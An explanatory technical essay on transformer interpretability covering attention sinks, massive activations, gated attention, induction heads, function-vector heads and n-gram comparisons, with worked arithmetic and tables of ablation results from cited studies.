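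The softmax explains why tokens with little meaning can matter so much. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 8 and each of 100 other tokens a score of 0. The first token gets a weight of $e^8/(e^8+100)=0.968$, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.032. If the first token is removed, the other tokens share a weight of 1, about 31 times as much as before. The head used to add almost nothing from these tokens, but now it adds the full average of their values. This happens in every head with a sink at once.

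### Large weights, small contributions

The norm-based analysis that Kobayashi and colleagues applied to BERT also shows how little a sink may add to a head's output. It measures the length (or norm) of each position's contribution,

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O\|=\alpha_{ij}\,\|x_jW_VW_O\|$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. A sink with a short vector therefore adds little despite its large weight.

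Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found such short vectors in LLaDA, a language model that fills in a text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Over 10,000 sink tokens, the average length of the value vector was 2.36, against 7.60 for 10,000 ordinary tokens. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to an average sink and 0.4 to an average ordinary token, the two contributions have lengths of 1.42 and 3.04. The sink has most of the weight but less than a third of the total length. (These are lengths before multiplication by $W_O$, which could change the ratio.)

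The length of a sink's value vector can still overstate what the sink contributes. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes an account in which this vector is nearly the same for every text, so attending to the sink amounts to adding a fixed bias. Even a long vector of this kind gives later layers no information about the words in the prompt. Only the amount of the vector that is added varies, depending on how well the other tokens matched the query.

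### How the first token becomes a sink

Sun and colleagues traced the process in Llama and Qwen models. It starts with the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. Every head therefore gives that token a weight of 1, and an attention block applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text. In the early layers, this pushes its vector towards a particular direction, $s$. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary develop extreme values when they come first, but rarely do so anywhere else. The exceptions are mainly rare characters whose vectors training has hardly changed.

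Next, an early feed-forward block amplifies the vector. In Llama 2 7B this happens in the second layer. The block multiplies two projections of its input together, so for a few channels (individual entries of the vector) the output is approximately

$$\lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalized input and $\lambda$ is very large. Because of the square, a vector that lines up with $s$ produces an enormous output, while most vectors produce almost none. The same direction triggers all the affected channels, which explains why they jump together and keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. The results are called massive activations. Later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these channels, so the massive activations stay in the residual stream until a block near the end of the network adds values of similar size and opposite sign.

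Each block in between normalizes the vector before using it, scaling it to a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of channels. Suppose a vector has 4,096 channels, one at 1,000 and the rest at 1 or −1. Its length is about 1,002, and normalization reduces it to 64. The large entry becomes 63.9 and the others shrink to about ±0.06. An ordinary vector made only of ones and minus ones already has a length of 64, so normalization doesn't change it. With the large entry present, normalization therefore shrinks the differences between first tokens by a factor of about 16, leaving nearly the same vector in every text.

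A nearly constant vector produces a nearly constant key. In some heads, the queries lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, so almost every position gives it a high score and the head has a sink. In other heads, the queries are no closer to this key than to ordinary ones, and the weights depend on the content of the text.

Periods and newlines can become sinks in much the same way. In several early-layer heads, such a token attends mainly to itself, much as the first token can attend only to itself. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, the start marker and the first newline have residual stream vectors hundreds of times longer than the median, while later newlines have vectors of ordinary length.

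Other work has found the same sequence. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the jump in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B and the sinks one layer later. They also report that the normalization just before the feed-forward block enlarges the first token much more than the rest. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the first token's length and the attention it receives rise sharply at the same layer.

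### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

Close timing suggests, but doesn't establish, that massive activations cause sinks. Sun and colleagues therefore trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, usually on 100 billion tokens, and changed one part of the design or training at a time. The third column below gives the share of heads whose attention to the first token exceeds a threshold, unlike the 46.7% above, which is a share of attention.

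| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Squashing each channel separately instead of normalizing | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention blocks in place of all feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| No weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
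| Training only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

Sinks don't need massive activations. When the model squashes each channel separately, one huge entry can no longer shrink the others, and the huge entries disappear, yet more heads have a sink than before. Massive activations don't guarantee sinks either, since the model trained only on later positions has activations ten times as large as the baseline's and far fewer sinks. So sinks form through normalization when the model's design allows it, and another way when it doesn't. Sun and colleagues give only one figure for each setting, so I would not read anything into the difference between 46.0% and 44.7%, but the larger differences are hard to attribute to chance.

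Evidence from an ordinary pretrained model supports the same conclusion. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) consider a sink formed when at least half the heads in a layer give the first token an average weight above 0.3. By this definition, 10 prompts produced a sink in layer 3 of Qwen3 and 40 produced one in layer 7. Under a strict criterion, the massive activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups, three layers after the early sinks, so it could not have caused them.

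### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 reaches the same result with different parts. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, and each head adds a learned constant $b$, the query bias, to every query. If $q_i$ is the query without this constant and $k_j$ is a key, their dot product is

$$(q_i+b)\cdot k_j=q_i\cdot k_j+b\cdot k_j$$

The last term depends on $j$ but not on $i$, so it shifts a position's score by the same amount for every query. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that it is unusually large for the first position. The first layer's MLP turns that position's vector into a signal with a few very large entries, and the key matrices and query biases have large products at those same entries. The researchers then changed parts of the trained model and measured the average weight on the first token over 300 examples of prose, mathematics and code.

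| Intervention | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Use the second position's vector at the first position | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP-processed signals of the first two positions | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the unprocessed position vectors | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLP blocks | 0.283 |
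| Zero the three key-matrix columns at the large entries | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

GPT-2's heavy attention to the first token, known as an attention sink, depends on the token's position and hardly at all on which word it is. The position has this effect only after the MLP has processed it. The query bias accounts for a little over half of the attention weight on the first token, so something else in the model must also contribute.

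These interventions show only what the trained GPT-2 relies on. Models without query biases or position vectors also learn sinks, so no component of this circuit is essential for learning one. A method that removes the sink from GPT-2 may therefore do nothing in Llama. Since quite different designs learn the same behaviour, training probably rewards the behaviour itself.

### What training might reward

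The most common account is that a sink lets a head do nothing. The weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, and a first token with a small value vector can take most of the weight while adding little to the output. In the streaming example, the first token had a score of 8 and took nearly all the weight from 100 tokens with scores of 0. If one of those tokens matches the query with a score of 10, it gets a weight of 0.877 and the sink's weight drops to 0.119. The sink's score acts as a threshold that another token's score must exceed before the head writes much.

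*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a version of this for a task in which the model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a marked position and zero everywhere else. To bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, a model with one softmax attention layer must put a weight arbitrarily close to 1 on a fixed sink at every unmarked position. For models with several layers, the proof shows only that at least one layer must have a sink at some unmarked position. In trained single-layer models, replacing softmax with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, removed the sink without reducing accuracy.

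The proof shows that sinks are necessary for an artificial task, so we can't infer from it how many of a language model's sinks are necessary. The model that Sun and colleagues trained only on later positions used an ordinary softmax and matched the baseline's perplexity with less than a third as many sink heads, though it may have used sinks at positions other than the first.

Barbero and colleagues proposed in 2025 that sinks protect against over-mixing. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares repeated attention to stirring paints until they are all one colour. To put numbers on this, suppose two positions hold the values 0 and 1, and in each layer both move towards the other by a tenth of the gap between them. The gap shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per layer, and after 32 layers it is 0.0008. If they move by only a hundredth, the gap is still 0.52. By sending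 weight to a token with a small value, a sink would slow the mixing. (A real model also has MLP blocks, which can pull the positions apart again.)

Most observations fit both accounts, because a head that does nothing also mixes nothing. Training length offers a partial test. If sinks mainly prevented over-mixing, we would expect more of them in models trained on longer texts, because there are more tokens to mix. When Sun and colleagues raised the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the share of sink heads rose only from 42.1% to 46.0%. When they left out all predictions before position 2,048, the share fell to 1.2%, though perplexity also rose slightly, to 10.6. We would expect neither result if over-mixing were the main reason for sinks. The researchers' explanation is that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby words by reducing the influence of distant ones. That fits the sink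 heads' strong preference for nearby tokens, but I don't think it fully explains the drop to 1.2%, since the number of distant words to ignore is even larger at position 3,000.

A small experiment by Rizwan and colleagues also favours the do-nothing account. They trained eight-layer models with about a million parameters to find a value hidden in filler text. When the models also had to predict every token of the filler, half of which was random, 31.6% of attention went to the first token, compared with 4.9% when they had to produce only the final answer. The architecture and the danger of over-mixing were the same in both cases, and accuracy hardly changed (32.0% against 33.3%). But the first token's share ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across the three runs that predicted filler, and the models barely learned the task, scoring not far above the 25% they would get by returning any value in the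 text.

Another suggestion is that a sink stores information for later use. According to an analysis of models that process images and text, cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink contains global information that shapes the output. In a causal text model, the first token can't summarize the prompt because the mask prevents it from receiving anything from later tokens. A sink on a later newline or image patch could contain such a summary.

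Shi and colleagues attribute the heavy attention to the first token's representation. After the massive activation appears, this representation collapses to nearly the same direction for every input, which makes attention patterns more alike across texts. Hiding some of the affected channels from the attention blocks weakened the sinks and raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average on five benchmarks from 64.4 to about 64.9. They recommend moderating sinks rather than eliminating them. Their account describes sink formation well in many models, but the model that squashes each channel separately has plenty of sinks without any massive activation to cause the collapse.

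### Giving heads another way to do nothing

If heads use sinks because they have no other way to do nothing, a model that gives them another way should have fewer sinks. Gated attention does this by multiplying a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current vector. When these numbers are near zero, the head writes almost nothing, wherever it attends.

Rizwan and colleagues report that such a gate cut first-token attention in Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter model from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. When all heads shared one gate value, the activations still shrank, but 30.1% of attention went to the first token. Sun and colleagues likewise found sinks in 6.4% of heads when each head had its own gate, but in 31.2% when there was a single gate for each token. Most sinks remained when the gates did not depend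 on the current vector. Perplexity was between 10.0 and 10.2 in all these models.

This is the strongest evidence for the do-nothing account, because the sinks disappear only when each head's output can be turned on or off at each token. It also limits the advice from Shi and colleagues. Eliminating sinks may well harm a model that has learned to depend on them, but a model trained with gates works without them, without any increase in perplexity.

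Another remedy adds an artificial sink, a learned score that is included in the softmax but does not correspond to any token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested this and found that the artificial sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while in others the first token remained the main sink. The final design omits it. If heads need only somewhere to put unused weight, it is unclear why some would still rely mainly on the first token. Perhaps both sinks work equally well, and a head keeps whichever it happens to learn first.

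Kimi K3, a newer model with a context window of a million tokens, replaces ordinary attention with linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and uses gated attention in the other 24. Linear attention summarizes earlier text in a state of fixed size. Rizwan and colleagues point out that nobody had published attention-sink measurements for such a model at that length. They tested the ideas in small models instead.

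| Model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax attention | 31.6% |
| Softmax attention with a gate | 26.1% |
| Linear layers mixed with gated attention | 18.3% |
| The same, with attention over the outputs of earlier layers | 20.2% |

The test doesn't show whether the newer designs remove sinks. The gate's effect was much smaller than the variation between training runs, and Rizwan and colleagues call the result inconclusive. After 1,500 training steps the average gate value was 0.686, against 0.116 in the 15-billion-parameter model, so the small model had not learned to close its gates. Both mixed models scored below chance on the retrieval task, which makes their attention hard to interpret.

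Their measurements at different lengths are more useful. When they ran the ordinary model on texts of 768 tokens instead of 96, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 12.6%. Under an even split, its share would have fallen faster, from about 1% to 0.13%, so the sink grew from roughly 30 times an even share to 97 times. Comparisons of percentages from texts of different lengths need to account for this.

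### Sinks in models without a causal mask or a softmax

Diffusion language models such as LLaDA start from a text of masked tokens and fill them in over many steps, and every position can attend to every other. They still use the softmax and still have sinks, but Zhang and colleagues found that the sinks move between steps and often fall on tokens that are still masked. This supports the softmax account, because sinks form even without a causal mask. The causal mask seems to determine where they form.

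Zhang and colleagues added a token that attends only to itself but that all other tokens can attend to. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 65.5% to 68.2%. In a smaller model, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 55.5%, and putting the token at the end of the text worked about as well as putting it at the start. Not every benchmark improved. Gated attention helped the smaller model but reduced the larger one's score to 53.0%, so gates added to an already trained model, as they were here, aren't a reliable substitute for the extra token.

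Mamba is harder to reconcile with the softmax account because it is a state-space model, which processes text through a running state and has no softmax. One can still write its output at each position as a sum over earlier tokens and treat the coefficients as a hidden attention map. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) does this for Falcon-Mamba-7B. The map was fairly even in the early layers, but concentration on the first token grew with depth and dominated the last layers.

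One explanation for the heavy attention to the first token uses a simplified mathematical model that treats depth as continuous time. The first token receives nothing from any other token, so its vector stays fixed while it influences the vectors of later tokens. Under strong assumptions, including parameters that stay constant with depth, almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at the first token's vector or its exact opposite. Nguyen and colleagues extend the argument to causal transformers.

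So a softmax isn't necessary for heavy reliance on the first token, and processing text in order may be enough. But I doubt this is the same phenomenon as attention sinks in transformers. Mamba's coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one, so a head-like unit has no surplus weight to dispose of. In the simplified model, the first token also makes the other vectors more alike, which sinks are supposed to prevent according to the over-mixing account.

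### Reading a map that has a sink

When a head puts a large weight on the first token, it is usually adding little at the position it attends from, and the weight is almost no evidence about the first word. Replacing that word with another while keeping the position tests whether the word matters. Deleting the position also removes the attention sink, so the output may change greatly even if the word was irrelevant.

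The rest of the attention map is easier to read once the sinks are set aside. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* set them aside for all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B and sorted the remaining weight by what it went to, such as an earlier copy of the current token, a matching bracket or the start of a paragraph. Twelve categories covered 82.7% of it. About half went to the current token and those near it. A third of the heads accounted for half of the total.

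When combining heads, it is better to average them before removing the sink than after. Suppose one head gives 0.95 of its attention to the sink, 0.04 to "river" and 0.01 to "the", while another gives 0.1 to the sink, 0.1 to "river" and 0.8 to "bank". If we remove the sink from each head, rescale the remaining weights to sum to one and then average, "river" comes out slightly ahead of "bank", 0.46 to 0.44, because the first head now counts as much as the second even though it was doing almost nothing. If we average first, then remove the sink and rescale, "bank" gets 0.84 and "river" 0.15. Multiplying each weight by the length of its transformed value vector before averaging is better still, because it also corrects for sinks that nobody has identified. Attention rollout, which multiplies averaged maps through the layers, neither removes the sink nor adjusts for vector length, so it can assign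 the first token a large share of an output to which its content contributed nothing.

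## Induction heads: how a model continues a repeated sequence

An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence that already appeared in the same text. If "Ada Byron" occurs once and "Ada" occurs again, the head attends to "Byron" and makes "Byron" more likely as the next token. The weight on "Byron" is therefore a good clue to the prediction, unlike a large weight on an attention sink. The head relies on another head in an earlier layer to find "Byron", and its attention map doesn't show how this happens. Elhage and colleagues discovered this two-head circuit in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs.

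### The circuit on one short sequence

Suppose a model reads the text "Ada Byron met Ada" with a start marker in front. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. Its OV circuit copies the identity of that earlier token into a separate part of the residual stream. The vector at "Byron" now encodes both the current token, "Byron", and the previous token, "Ada".

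In the second layer, the induction head's query at the last position encodes "Ada". Each key encodes the previous token instead of the token at its own position, so the query matches the key at "Byron". The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Token | Mark left by the earlier head | Score for the query "Ada" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | None | 3 | 0.047 |
| Ada | The token before me was the start marker | 0 | 0.002 |
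| Byron | The token before me was "Ada" | 6 | 0.946 |
| met | The token before me was "Byron" | 0 | 0.002 |
| Ada | The token before me was "met" | 0 | 0.002 |

The induction head's OV circuit then copies the token it attends to, which raises the probability of "Byron". Because the circuit compares tokens with marks rather than using a stored list of pairs, it also works for pairs that never occurred in training.

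The word "met" has not appeared earlier, so no key matches its query. The start marker acts as a sink and, with the same scores, receives 0.87 of the attention.

### Composition between heads

Composition means that a later head uses what an earlier head wrote into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues distinguish K-, Q- and V-composition, according to whether the earlier head's output affects the later head's keys, queries or values. K- and Q-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves. For example, in V-composition, a head that attends to "bank" can pick up information that an earlier head brought there from "river".

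The induction circuit uses K-composition. Suppose the earlier head attends only to the previous token, and let $M$ be its OV circuit. After the first layer, the vector at position $j$ is $x_j+x_{j-1}M$. If we ignore normalization and what the earlier head adds to the query, the later head's score for position $j$, before division by $\sqrt{d}$, is

$$x_iW_QW_K^{\top}x_j^{\top}+x_iW_QW_K^{\top}M^{\top}x_{j-1}^{\top}$$

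The second term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. In an induction head, this term is large when the two are the same.

A one-layer model has only the first term, so its score for "Byron" can't depend on which token came before "Byron". Apart from the effect of position, the final "Ada" gives "Byron" the same score in "Ada Byron met Ada" as in "Ada Lovelace met Byron. Ada". A one-layer model can still copy in a cruder way, by attending to earlier tokens that often follow the current one in its training data. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model did a significant amount of copying, but it can't recognise that an unfamiliar pair has just occurred.

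The circuit can also be built with Q-composition instead of K-composition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes evidence of this in GPT-2, which stores position information in the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the second "Ada" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head's query then shifts this position forward by one, so the head attends to the token after the first "Ada". Its attention pattern is the same as with K-composition.

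### The prefix-matching score

In ordinary text, a head might attend to "Byron" simply because "Byron" often follows "Ada". Olsson and colleagues therefore test heads on random tokens. They take 25 of them, repeat the sequence four times, and put a start marker in front. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes from a token to the tokens that followed the same token in earlier copies. For a sequence $r_1,\dots,r_n$ with a single repeat $r'_1,\dots,r'_n$, this is

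$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a(r'_i\to r_{i+1})$$

where $a$ is the attention weight and $r_{n+1}$ is the first token of the repeat. With $n=50$, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014, and a perfect induction head would score 1.

A high prefix-matching score shows that a head attends to the right place for continuing a repeated sequence, even when word statistics don't help. The head may still not copy the token there. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored high but lowered the probability of the token they attended to. Their definition of an induction head therefore also requires copying, which they measure from the head's output.

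An induction head's attention map also leaves out the previous-token head. Someone who saw only the previous-token head's map would probably conclude that the head supplies local context and miss its role in finding repeats. The way the two heads combine is also easy to get wrong. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a bug in their measurements of composition and found that two of their model's induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

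Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the simple description of the circuit more directly in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. In two-layer models, he replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the head's effect on prediction error remained. Attending only to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's effect. Attending only to the first token and to exact matches preserved about 65% of the induction head's effect, and including matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%. The description therefore accounts for most of what the induction head does, but about a quarter of its effect comes from something else.

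### Evidence from training and ablation

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in its prompt to better predict later text, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most of it in language models of every size. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it falls as predictions improve.

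"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period. The one-layer model never formed them, and its in-context learning remained weak.

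The models' predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the passage.

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the design of small models so that each key was a mixture of the current and previous tokens' keys:

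$$k_j\leftarrow s\,k_j+(1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learned its own $s$, between 0 and 1. This makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. As predicted, a one-layer model now showed the sudden improvement, and a two-layer model showed it earlier than usual.

The strongest evidence came from removing heads one at a time. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. These ablations kept the attention weights fixed from an ordinary run, so they measured what each head contributed to the output but not how it influenced where later heads attended. They therefore can't show how much the previous-token head matters to the circuit.

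Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence separately for different models:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They did not ablate heads in their large models, partly because of the cost. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so the matching dates are less impressive there. Perhaps the models learned to combine heads in many ways at the same time, and induction was only the easiest combination to detect. (The next section discusses the training data that make induction worth learning.)

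### Few-shot learning in Llama-3-8B

"In-context learning" often means few-shot learning, in which a model solves a new problem after seeing several solved examples in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested whether induction heads matter for this ability in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B) with average outputs. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

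The tasks used made-up labels, so the model had to learn from the prompt. For example, "X H X H" is labeled "Foo" because it repeats a pair of letters, while a random sequence is labeled "Bar". In the word tasks, one label goes with pairs such as a fruit and an animal, and the other with pairs such as a piece of furniture and a profession. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would give 50%.

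| Task | Full model | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pair of letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| One letter, then another three times | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Letters mirrored around a centre | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Fruit and animal, or furniture and profession | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
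| Vegetable and vehicle, or body part and instrument | 99.4 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 67.2 | 97.7 |

On the letter tasks, ablating about ten heads removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. The word tasks were more robust, but ablating 3% of the heads still hurt performance far more than the control did. Crosbie and Shutova also report that on standard language tasks, ablating induction heads brought few-shot accuracy close to what the models achieved without examples.

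They then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. On the first letter task, blocking this attention in the top 3% of heads reduced accuracy to 58.7%, close to the 51.5% with the heads ablated. On the fruit and animal task, accuracy was 82.2% with the attention blocked and 69.4% with the heads ablated. Induction-like attention explains much of what these heads contribute, but they evidently do something else useful on the word tasks.

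### Function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) argue that function-vector heads, rather than induction heads, are mainly responsible for few-shot learning. Suppose a prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, then ends with Peru. The model can't copy "Lima" because it isn't in the prompt, so it has to work out that the task is to name capitals. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of this task, called a function vector, in the model's activations.

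To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt use a method from earlier work by Todd and colleagues. They record a head's average output $\bar a$ over intact prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer teaches the task, and replace the head's output with $\bar a$. The head's score is

$$S_{FV}=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's prediction for the correct answer $y$. A high score means that the head's usual output helps the model do the task even though the examples are misleading. In most of the models, adding the combined average outputs of the top 2% of heads to the residual stream restored most of the accuracy that shuffling had removed.

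Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores were still related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors.

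This relation makes ablation results harder to interpret. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, much as Crosbie and Shutova had found. They then repeated the test but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy. The difference in importance between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model they mattered about equally. These results are averages over 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt.

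The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers, so these heads would be expected to do better in a test of few-shot accuracy than induction heads, which were chosen for their attention to random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing guards against overfitting to particular tasks, but doesn't remove this advantage. The finding that induction heads did no better than random heads is harder to explain away.

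The evidence from Llama-3-8B may also hold in part despite this criticism. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the correct label already appears in the prompt after similar examples, so a model can do well by attending to it and copying it. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks, including many where copying helps less. But the attention-blocking test doesn't rule out Yin and Steinhardt's explanation, since a function-vector head may also need to attend to the example labels to identify the task. Repeating the letter and word tasks while leaving the function-vector heads intact would help separate the two explanations.

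### Falling loss and few-shot accuracy

The answer also depends on which kind of in-context learning one measures. Removing induction heads hardly affected few-shot accuracy in the larger models. Yin and Steinhardt also repeated their ablations using the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, averaged over 10,000 texts. On this measure, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew.

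Ordinary text repeats names, phrases and technical terms, which an induction head can copy. There is much more to copy by the 500th token than at the 50th. A few-shot prompt may instead test whether the model can identify a task and produce an answer that appears nowhere in the text.

Olsson and colleagues' results already suggested that the loss measure misses some of what people mean by in-context learning. After the early jump, the difference in loss was nearly the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Few-shot ability generally improves with size, so the two measures aren't interchangeable. Larger models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which a comparison of the 50th and 500th tokens leaves out. The measure can also improve when a model gets worse. In the small models without MLPs, removing most heads other than induction heads increased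 the difference in loss, apparently because it harmed ordinary predictions and left more for in-context learning to correct.

Induction heads remain important in somewhat larger models with MLPs when the task is to continue patterns in the prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on synthetic token sequences by setting the outputs of all induction heads to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

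Olsson and colleagues' claim is best supported for predictions that depend on repeating earlier text. I would not extend it to few-shot learning in general, at least in models with more than a billion parameters.

Induction heads may still help models acquire few-shot learning during training. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven models in the Pythia family through 143,000 training steps. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to improve. Function-vector heads became noticeable only around step 16,000. Many of them had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

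Induction may be a simpler skill that prepares a head to represent tasks. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs throughout training, and their induction scores may fall because their attention is spread across more uses. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also hurt few-shot accuracy, which is hard to explain if few-shot learning depends on combining the two. A more direct test of whether one leads to the other would be to prevent induction heads from forming during training and check whether function-vector heads still appear.

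## Which patterns in training text a model learns, and when

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, so the model tends to learn whatever in the training text makes that token easier to predict. The simplest patterns are counts of short word sequences. If "time" nearly always follows "once upon a", a model can complete the phrase from these counts alone. Copying from earlier in the prompt, as induction heads do, is more complicated, and models learn it later.

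### Predictions that match word counts

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. To predict what comes after "the tired dog", an n-gram model finds every place in the training text where that phrase occurs and counts the words that follow it. Long sequences rarely repeat, so many contexts have no counts. Backoff, a traditional remedy, drops words from the start of the context until the remaining words occur in the training text.

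Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared transformers with a richer set of rules. Each rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and either keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. If $\alpha$ is the resulting pattern, the rule gives token $t$ the probability

$$R_\alpha(t)=\frac{\#(\alpha\,t)}{\#(\alpha\,*)}$$

where $\#$ counts occurrences in the training text and $*$ is the wildcard. The counts below are invented.

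| Treatment of "tired" | Pattern | Occurrences | Followed by "slept" | Probability of "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | the tired dog | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Wildcard | the * dog | 400 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Drop | the dog | 1,000 | 30 | 0.03 |

Nguyen chose these operations to resemble attention, which can use a token, ignore it or treat many different tokens alike. The resemblance is loose, and Nguyen doesn't examine any attention weights.

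For each token of unseen text, Nguyen searched several hundred rules for the one whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's, then checked whether both had the same top prediction. One transformer had 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and the other had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of tokens for which the top predictions agreed.

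| Rules available | TinyStories, up to 3 tokens | TinyStories, up to 7 | Wikipedia, up to 3 | Wikipedia, up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff only | 48.7 | 56.7 | 42.9 | 43.9 |
| Best rule that keeps all of the last few tokens | 52.2 | 65.6 | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| Best rule that keeps or drops tokens | 53.1 | 71.1 | 47.9 | 58.3 |
| Best of all rules | 54.3 | 78.0 | 48.8 | 65.0 |

With a different measure of closeness, the best results rise to 79% and 68%.

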